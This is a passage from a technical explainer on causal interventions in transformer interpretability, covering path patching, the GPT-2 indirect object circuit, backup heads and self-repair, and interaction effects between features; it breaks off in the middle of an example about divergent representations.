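Some papers mix the two vocabularies. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses "indirect effect" for the result of ordinary activation patching and "direct effect" for the result with later components held fixed. The first term fits if the input is the treatment, and the second fits if the feature is the treatment. In the example, the indirect effect would be 1 and the direct effect would be 2, but they don't add up to a total effect.

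In a transformer, we can calculate a component's direct effect on the output scores without running the model again. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs. The model divides this sum by a measure of its size, a step called normalisation, and then computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the resulting values. If we keep the divisor fixed, we can use those weights to calculate how much a change in one component's output changes each score. Only components at the last position can affect the next token's score directly, because information from other positions has to pass through an attention head.

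### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure how one attention head, the sender, affects a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream or one of the inputs of a later head. A head has three such inputs: its queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what information it moves. The procedure is:

1. Run the original prompt and an altered prompt, and store every head's output on both.
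2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered prompt. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert only the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the outcome with that of the original run.

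Because the MLPs recompute their outputs, "direct" here means "without passing through another attention head". In the earlier example, this procedure would give a direct effect of 2 if *c* were a head and 1 if *c* were an MLP.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths through a network. Where a component feeds several others, they made a separate copy of it for each one, and they repeated this back to the input. Each path then starts from its own copy of the input, so a researcher can change one copy without affecting the other paths.

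Suppose a network has two layers that each add their output to the stream. The first layer doubles the input, and the second squares whatever it receives. On an input of 1, the stream becomes 1 + 2 = 3 after the first layer, and the second layer adds 9, for an output of 12. To test only the path through both layers, we set the input to 0 along that path, so the first layer contributes 0 to what the second layer receives. The second layer then receives 1 instead of 3 and adds 1 instead of 9, so the output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Setting the first layer's output to 0 everywhere would give 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Of this total drop of 10, 8 comes through the second layer and 2 comes directly from the first.

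#### Testing an explanation of induction

A hypothesis in this framework lists the paths that are supposed to matter. The researcher feeds a different input to all the other paths and checks whether the output stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test a well-known explanation of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, GPT-2 predicts "athan". According to the explanation, one head records at each position which token came before it. A later "induction head" uses this record to find the token that followed the current one last time, and copies it.

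The experiment used a transformer with two layers, eight attention heads per layer, and no MLPs. An explanation scored 100% if its chosen paths reproduced the model's error on every token, and 0% if it did no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. The simple explanation scored 28.2%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing the heads to match several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also tends to repeat earlier words whatever the context, and including the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%.

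A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that the list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network whose output is the majority vote of identical components. Any majority of them reproduces the output perfectly, so the test would not reveal that the others also contribute.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for important connections. It starts at the output and replaces the value passed along one connection at a time. If the outcome changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. Otherwise, it keeps the connection and tests the ones that feed into it.

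### Tracing a circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues traced paths by hand in GPT-2 small, working backwards from the output. They used the indirect object task, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The altered prompts contained three unrelated names.

The researchers first took the final residual stream as the receiver and tested every head at the last position. Only a few heads had a large effect. Replacing any of three heads, the **name movers**, sharply lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and replacing either of two others, the **negative name movers**, raised it. The name movers copy the name they attend to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among a name mover's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

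The next receivers were the name movers' queries, which determine where these heads attend. Four earlier heads strongly affected these queries. Replacing the contributions of all four shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so Wang and colleagues called them **S-inhibition heads**.

These four heads could be passing on the repeated name or its position. To find out, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with values from prompts that changed one or both. Reversing only the position signal changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that the model now favoured "John". Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. The results roughly fit the formula

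logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*,

where *p* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16.

The S-inhibition heads get this information from the second "John", so the researchers next tested which heads affect the values they read there. They found two kinds. **Duplicate token heads** attend from the second "John" to the first, while **induction heads** attend to the word after the first. One more step back, through the induction heads' keys, led to **previous token heads**. The complete circuit has seven groups:

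| Group | Heads | Function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | 2 | record at the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | supply similar information by matching the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | carry the information to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
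| Name movers | 3 | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy the name when the name movers are missing |

With all other heads replaced by their average outputs, this circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. If GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" increased the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%, while mentioning "John" again lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

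### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages, to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with the name movers still knocked out and found other heads that now affected the output directly. They kept the eight strongest that weren't already in another group and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers even on intact runs, but the other four are more varied.

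The two negative name movers also contributed to the recovery. After the knockout, their effect on the logit difference became less negative, and one head's effect became positive. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in this experiment to these two heads. They counteract name copying by earlier heads, so removing the name movers leaves them less to counteract. The backup heads compensate by a different mechanism.

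A researcher who had tested the name movers only by knocking them out might have concluded that they hardly matter, because other parts of the network compensated for their loss. Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for working without them.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* tested for similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For 1,209 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, the researchers replaced one layer's output at the last position with its values on 15 other prompts and measured the change in the score of the model's original top answer. This change is the layer's total effect. They compared it with the layer's direct effect, calculated from its output on the unmodified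 run.

Removing a layer should also damage any later layers that rely on it, so the researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

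They then added up the changes in the direct effects of all the later layers. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of what the removed layer had contributed. This compensation tracked the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit explained 92% of the variance. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act mainly through later layers.

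Two mechanisms produce this compensation. In the first, another attention layer acts as a backup and contributes more. In the second, late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer lower it less when the layer promoting that answer is missing. The component *c* = −*m* in the earlier example works this way. If *m* drops from 1 to 0, the output loses 2 directly, but *c* stops subtracting 1, so the total loss is only 1, even though no component has taken over the function of *m*. At layer 23, the second mechanism produced almost all the compensation.

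The result rules out dropout as a general explanation of self-repair, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

### Self-repair after removing a single head

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads and tested models on the kind of text used to train them, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

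self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in models of several sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

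Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies every remaining contribution. Let *r* be the old divisor divided by the new one. If no other component changes, the score changes by

(*r* − 1) × original score + *r* × change in the head's direct effect.

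Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *r* is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component's output has changed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because the fraction varies so much. The size of the offset also depends on the inserted value. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with values from other text reduced the normalisation divisor on 91% of these tokens, while replacing it with zeros reduced the divisor on all of them.

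A few neurons in the last MLP also contribute a lot to restoring a head's direct effect. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons normally counteract the head's effect and do so less when the head is removed. The neurons involved differ between prompts.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, in which each layer refines a draft answer held in the residual stream. If an early head fails to do a task, the stream still carries the signal that the task is undone, and a later head can respond to it. This fits the backup name movers, which start copying names when they receive the input that the name movers normally read. It fits less well with induction and previous token heads, which, anecdotally, don't seem to be repaired.

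Later work tries to distinguish backups from other kinds of compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the effect of removing each component twice, once with a chosen set of components intact and once with that set removed. Removing a backup has little effect in the first case and a large effect in the second, while removing an irrelevant component has little effect in either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether apparent self-repair is really repair, and measures how effects change as a component's strength varies, not only when the component is deleted. In the earlier example, *c* offsets half of *m*'s direct effect at any strength, whereas a true backup would respond mainly when *m* was missing.

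Another possibility is that later layers compensate for any large disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in a vision model by comparing the effect of removing a block with that of random changes of the same size. The compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the change.

Self-repair makes a component's importance harder to measure, but removal experiments are still useful. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate often leaves them near the top of the ranking. Components close to the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified. Measuring both the direct and total effects helps identify important components when other parts of the network mask the effect of removing them.

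### The recanting witness

Statisticians had defined effects along particular paths long before researchers used them on transformers. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) divides the connections in a causal graph into open ones, which carry the values that result from the treatment, and blocked ones, which carry the values that would have occurred without it. Both meanings of "direct effect" are special cases. We get the input's direct effect by blocking the connections that leave the feature, and the feature's own direct effect by opening only the route from the input through the feature straight to the output.

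Avin and colleagues use the example of the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and it also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose we want to know what AZT would do if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. We then need each patient's pneumonia status *with* AZT for the direct path from pneumonia to survival, and the same patient's status *without* AZT for the path through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because it has to take different values along different paths, like a witness who changes their story.

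They prove that no set of experiments can determine the effect in general if there is a recanting witness. Their proof constructs two models that give the same results in every experiment. We can adapt it to the AZT example by assuming three equally common types of patient:

| Patient type | World A: pneumonia without AZT | World A: with AZT | World B: pneumonia without AZT | World B: with AZT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
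| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |

In both worlds, a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT, so a trial can't distinguish them. Suppose patients die only if they have pneumonia and receive no antibiotics. If everyone takes AZT but gets only the antibiotics they would have received without it, two thirds of patients die in World A (types 2 and 3), but only one third die in World B (type 2).

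The problem doesn't arise for painkillers, because in this example headaches affect survival only through painkillers. We can block that whole route where it leaves AZT, so no variable needs two values at once. Avin and colleagues also note that we can determine the effect in linear models even when there is a recanting witness.

In path patching, the sender is usually a recanting witness, passing its value on the altered prompt to the receiver and its value on the original prompt to everything else. We can still measure the effect in a network because we can store both values. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues duplicate components so that each recipient gets the value it needs, and they show that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. We can compute this effect exactly for a given pair of prompts, without assuming linearity.

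Researchers with access to the network can make one head send two different values at the same time, but no ordinary input can, so the measurement describes a state that the network never reaches in normal use. Researchers also have to decide which paths to measure. Even if we treat each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs as a single component and ignore token positions, a path can pass through or skip each of the 24, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, paths.

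## When a feature's effect depends on the rest of the network

The same replacement can change the output greatly in one run and not at all in another, because the rest of the network is in a different state. The interaction, which is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect, measures this difference:

interaction = Y(1, M1) − Y(0, M1) − Y(1, M0) + Y(0, M0)

When a feature's effect depends on the rest of the network, replacing its value in only one of two runs gives a measurement that is correct for that run but may be very inaccurate for the other.

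### AND gates and OR gates

Small networks can show the extremes. Suppose the input *x* is 0 or 1, the feature is *m* = *x*, and a second route carries *b* = *x*. With output *y* = ReLU(*m* + *b* − 1), the network is an AND gate, because *y* is 1 only when *m* and *b* are both 1. With *y* = min(1, *m* + *b*), it is an OR gate, because *y* is 1 when either is 1. The last column shows *y* = *m* + *b* for comparison.

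| | AND | OR | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y(0, M0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(0, M1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1, M0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1, M1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With *x* = 1 as the clean input, denoising misses the feature *m* in the AND gate because *b* is still 0, and noising misses it in the OR gate because *b* keeps the output at 1. Patching *b* gives the same results as patching *m*, so a researcher who uses the wrong method for a gate misses both of its inputs.

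Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that transformer components form AND gates when they work in series, as when a head depends on the output of an earlier head, and OR gates when they work in parallel, as a head and its backup do.

Experiments on recent models have found gaps of this kind. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, noising the two strongest attention layers disrupted the behaviour much more than denoising them restored it, which is the AND pattern. The study ranks components by the average of their noising and denoising scores, but that average can't by itself distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate, since both average 0.5.

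In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and keep about the same number of connections each time. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

To test the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task, and measured the change in the output with KL divergence. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR connection changed it little. Removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one. Almost all the OR connections into a component came from components with the same function, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions. This fits the idea that OR connections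 are interchangeable and AND connections are complementary. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since adopted the same three gates.

The labels depend on a cut-off. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, the method will mislabel some additive connections as AND or OR. A feature with an effect of 2.5 in one direction and 0.3 in the other may pass the cut-off in both and count as additive, even though it has almost no effect in one direction. Reporting both effects avoids this problem.

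### What makes the interaction large or small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues, whose "NIE" is the total indirect effect, derive a formula for the interaction.

Consider the residual stream just after a component has added its output. Changing the input from baseline to treatment moves the stream by two amounts: δ_M, the change in the component's own output, and δ_B, the change in everything that bypasses the component. The four runs include neither change, one of them, the other, or both, so they place the stream at the four corners of a parallelogram. Later layers turn the stream into the outcome, and the interaction depends on how curved that function is inside the parallelogram:

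interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|interaction| ≤ (size of δ_M) × (size of δ_B) × (greatest curvature in the parallelogram).

Suppose a network outputs *y* = *m* × *b*, and the treatment raises *m* from 0 to 2 and *b* from 0 to 3. The slope of *y* with respect to *m* is *b*, so the mixed second derivative is 1, and the formula gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. The four runs output 0, 0, 0 and 6, which also gives an interaction of 6.

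The interaction is therefore zero if the component's output doesn't change, if nothing else changes, or if the later layers respond to the two changes additively. The formula requires a smooth function. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the usual operations of a transformer are smooth enough. ReLU and min have kinks, so we have to compute the four runs directly for the gates above.

Because the bound is only an upper limit, large changes can still produce a small interaction. But it suggests that prompts that differ slightly should give similar results in both directions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each indirect effect and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement and 0.919 for the indirect object task when the altered prompt swapped names. It fell to 0.509 when the altered prompt used unrelated names, and was as low as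 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Even the heads that matter change rank. Some of this disagreement may still be about the order of heads that hardly matter, because most heads have effects close to zero.

### Which heads each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the indirect object task, paired each with a version containing unrelated names, and measured the logit difference in GPT-2 small. The table lists the average effects of nine heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The ranks order all 144 heads in the model from most helpful to most harmful.

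| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H0 | name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
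| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| L4H11 | previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Inserting L9H9's clean output into the altered run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Removing that output from the clean run (noising) lowers it by only 0.294, because the rest of the network compensates for most of the loss. Removing L9H6's output even *raises* the logit difference, by 0.473, so a researcher who used only noising would have classed L9H6, one of the three heads that copy the right name, as one of the most harmful in the model.

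The total indirect effect also ranks backup heads too low. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. These four rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect, but between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect.

Denoising alone leads to the opposite mistake. The circuit has nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, which supply the information that a name is repeated. All nine are in the top 26 by total indirect effect, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by pure indirect effect. If the altered prompt mentions Alice, Bob and Carol, a restored signal about repetition has no repeated name to act on. The S-inhibition head L8H6 has the largest total indirect effect of all 144 heads but ranks 133rd by pure indirect effect.

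The sign of the interaction means little without the sign of the effect. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interactions. L5H5 helps, and it helps more in the clean run. L10H7 lowers the score of the right name in both runs, but by less in the clean one.

These are averages, and the effect on a single prompt may be very different. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompts is larger than the size of its average.

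Swapping names instead of using unrelated ones makes the rankings agree better, but it misses part of the circuit. With swapped names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by total indirect effect, including L5H5, which ranks second with unrelated names. A swapped prompt still repeats a name, so replacing the output of a head that carries information about the repetition changes little, and two rankings can agree because they both miss such heads.

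### Replacing several features at once

So far, one feature has interacted with everything else in the network. When a researcher replaces several features together, their effects may not add up, because the features also interact with one another. Let L(A) be the drop in the outcome when feature A receives its baseline value in the treatment run, which is A's total indirect effect. For two features,

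L(A and B) = L(A) + L(B) + cross-interaction.

The cross-interaction is how much replacing B changes A's effect, or equally how much replacing A changes B's effect. We can treat *b* in the two gates as another feature. In both gates, replacing both features lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the AND gate, either replacement alone does the same, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the OR gate, neither replacement alone changes the output, so it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. These signs are the reverse of those in the first table because L measures what the network loses as we take features away.

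A similar gap separated the summed and joint effects of the neurons that Vig and colleagues studied. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a stranger case in the indirect object circuit. They replaced groups of heads in the clean run with their values from the prompts with unrelated names:

| Heads replaced | Drop in logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
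| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing every head lowers the logit difference less than replacing the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The drops from replacing the circuit and the other 118 heads separately add up to 6.19, which is about 2.5 more than the drop from replacing them together, so the cross-interaction is about −2.5. With the circuit intact, replacing the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model. With the circuit already replaced, replacing them raises the logit difference by 1.08, because they now push the model towards the wrong name.

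The usual test of a circuit, which replaces everything outside it, also gives the drop of 1.44. This test measures what the other heads contribute while the circuit is working, so it would not reveal that they make the right answer less likely when the circuit fails.

Cross-interactions between pairs of heads can show which heads depend on each other. The S-inhibition head L8H6 and the induction head L5H5 have total indirect effects of 1.214 and 1.082 and a cross-interaction of −0.503, so replacing both lowers the logit difference by about 1.79, less than the 2.30 their separate effects add up to. The S-inhibition head passes on information from the induction head, so replacing either one leaves the other with less to contribute. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repetition have negative cross-interactions, as we would expect of components in series.

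A negative interaction is an unreliable sign that a backup head covers for the name movers. If a head does cover for them, its effect should grow when they are missing, but for three of the four backups that resemble name movers, the effect hardly changes when the researchers replace all three name movers. Another backup, L10H2, has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A single head's interaction shows that its effect depends on the state of the network, but to find out which other heads are responsible, researchers have to replace them in combination, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the backups.

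Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same problem in larger components. In a task where GPT-2 small completes a year with a later one, ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. An earlier account of this circuit described its early MLPs mostly as a chain in which each relies on those before it. Ablating two MLPs in such a chain should lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects, which is a negative cross-interaction. The positive cross-interaction here suggests that each of these two MLPs partly compensates for the loss of the other, although nobody had tested combinations in this circuit before, so there is no independent result to compare it with.

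### Overdetermined and pre-empted causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that these difficulties come from the concept of causation used in most interpretability experiments. Under this concept, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if the event happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it. Replacement experiments apply this test to one component at a time.

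The test fails when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at once, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing just one changes nothing, and the test implies that neither rock mattered. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the OR gate has the same structure.

Mueller expects overdetermination in neural networks because they are so redundant. For example, engineers can remove many of a network's weights without much loss in performance. Redundancy can also come from the data. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms, another responds to political terms, and both activate a component that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions that always contain both kinds of term, either neuron may be enough by itself. A more varied set of questions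 would distinguish the two neurons.

In pre-emption, by contrast, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle first, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown hers. Mueller puts backup heads and the Hydra effect in this category. The distinction matters, for example, in a small network where *m* = *x*, a backup is *c* = ReLU(*x* − *m*), and the output is *y* = *m* + *c*. The backup is active only if the input is 1 and *m* is missing.

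| Run | *m* | *c* | *y* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline with *m* set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Treatment with *m* set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four outputs are the same as for the OR gate, so *m* again has a pure indirect effect of 1, a total indirect effect of 0 and an interaction of −1. The other feature in the OR gate has these effects too, but here the backup *c* is 0 on both inputs, so replacing it changes nothing in either direction. We see its effect only if we set *m* to 0 in the treatment run and then hold *c* at 0 as well, which lowers the output from 1 to 0.

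Mueller follows Heimersheim and Nanda in recommending replacement in both directions. A component counts as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if inserting its value produces the behaviour. This rule identifies both rocks as causes when they hit together, and *m* as a cause in the network with a backup, but it misses the backup. Mueller points out that pre-empted causes such as the backup are easier to look for, because a researcher can remove the components already found and see what takes over.

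He also writes that ordinary removal would detect the main component and miss only the backup. In the small network it would miss both, because the backup fully makes up for the loss of the main component. Real backups usually make up for only part of the loss, so ordinary removal normally still detects the main component.

Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many to search. He replies that some kinds of behaviour may be stored more redundantly than others, so researchers could systematically miss the causes of those kinds. The second is that causes in a neural network are a matter of degree, so a redundant component would still have some effect. He replies that researchers usually apply a cut-off when deciding what belongs in a circuit, and a redundant component's effect can easily fall below it.

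A more serious caveat, which he raises himself, is that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has a visible effect of its own. The two MLPs in the year task, for example, each had a clear effect alone. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues found come closer to overdetermination, since removing one did little, but they are in a small model, GPT-2 small. There is therefore good evidence for partial redundancy, but complete redundancy remains mostly a theoretical concern.

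### The cost of searching combinations

Only testing every combination of components is sure to find all the causes. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads.

Most searches are greedy, meaning they consider one component at a time and never revisit a decision. In an OR gate, a greedy search by noising that starts with *m* discards it, because replacing *m* alone changes nothing. This makes *b* essential, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with *b*, it would have kept *m* instead. Chen and colleagues found that circuits from repeated searches agreed more closely when the search used both noising and denoising, and that removing these circuits reduced task performance more. But the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than those from noising alone, and the researchers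 acknowledge that their contribution is largely theoretical.

Testing every component of the final circuit one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example based on XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. A network with the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ combines six components by XOR, and its output always equals *x*₂. One component carries *x*₂, and two others each carry *x*₁. These three form a circuit that also outputs *x*₂, because the two copies of *x*₁ cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but it still works if both copies of *x*₁ are removed together. The circuit therefore needs neither copy, even though each looks necessary when tested alone.

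Hadad and colleagues also compare the guarantees of different searches. To guarantee that removing any single component would break the circuit, a search may need a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of components, or roughly 20,000 for 144 heads. A much faster search needs a logarithmic number of tests, but it guarantees only that the circuit has at least one component whose removal would break it. Neither guarantee rules out the XOR case.

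Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, offer a practical compromise. They studied how Pythia-410M's preference between two words changes when a prompt contains 150 copies of "B" and 50 of "C" instead of the reverse. The search has three stages:

1. Rank the model's 384 heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changes between the two prompts, and keep the top 192.
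2. Test these heads individually and keep 48.
3. Build a set of up to 12 heads, adding one at a time and scoring each candidate together with the heads already in the set.

Half of the score measures how much of the effect disappears when the set's outputs are replaced with zeros. The other half measures how closely the effect reappears when those outputs are replaced with their averages from the other prompt, in both directions. Using removal as well as insertion helps with AND gates, where inserting one feature's value has no effect but removing that feature has a clear one.

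Li and colleagues compared these sets with same-sized sets of the heads that scored best individually in one direction of replacement. The maximum score was 2.

| Order of the symbols | Heads in the set | Scored together | Scored individually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All "B" first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| All "C" first | 12 | 1.414 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 3 | 1.830 | 1.695 |
| Random | about 7 | 1.689 | 1.520 |

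Scoring heads together gave a better set in every case, with the smallest advantage where the set contained only one head. The gains are modest, and the method is still greedy. With all "C" first, even 12 heads accounted for only about two thirds of the effect in the removal test. The results also come from one small model on an artificial task, though eight heads chosen on similar symbolic prompts also mattered for a task in ordinary language. Removing them lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads from the same layers.

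### Removing the interaction or reporting it

A researcher who wants to describe what a component does regardless of the rest of the network has a reason to remove the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept this reasoning but find that each way of doing it has a cost:

- Reporting only the pure indirect effect leaves out the interaction by definition, but this misses the heads that detect the repeated name.
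- Using more similar prompts makes the interaction smaller, but it can hide the same heads.
- Treating several components as one feature absorbs the interactions within the group. The group still interacts with everything outside it, as the circuit's 26 heads do with the other 118.

The only exact solution is to test all combinations, which is infeasible for any model of practical interest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction itself as a result, as epidemiologists do when studying how two causes of a disease combine. They warn that GPT-2's indirect object circuit is an unusually favourable case, because its heads form groups with distinct functions that other researchers had already identified by hand. When many components share a function, each interaction may mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

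Reporting interactions is still the better default because they are properties of the network, not measurement errors. Even an unexplained interaction is a useful warning that the feature's effect depends on where we measure it. To find out what a working model would lose without a head, we need the total indirect effect. The pure indirect effect could be wrong by a factor of nine, as it is for L9H9.

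A sensible rule is to make all four runs and report both indirect effects, with the interaction calculated for each pair of prompts before averaging. This costs little. The two ordinary runs serve for every feature, so testing GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both directions takes 290 runs per pair instead of 146. The results also suggest what to test next:

| Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Likely explanation | Next test |
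| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| large | about the same | the effect depends little on the rest of the network | replace the feature together with others and check that the effects add up |
| near zero | large | the feature needs other features that the treatment also changes | insert its treatment value together with theirs |
| large | near zero | something else can produce the same effect | replace it together with possible backups |
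| near zero | near zero | the feature is irrelevant, has the same value on both inputs, or is an inactive backup | change the contrast, or repeat both replacements after replacing the strongest features |

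## Replacements that give misleading results

As in the earlier ReLU example, a replacement can put a network into a state that no input produces. The measured effect is exact for that run, but it may come from a mechanism the network never uses on real inputs. This problem is separate from interaction, which can be large even when every state is realistic.

Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of a network that chooses between two answers by the sign of

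y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄.

On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄.

| Run | State | y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Treatment | (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 |
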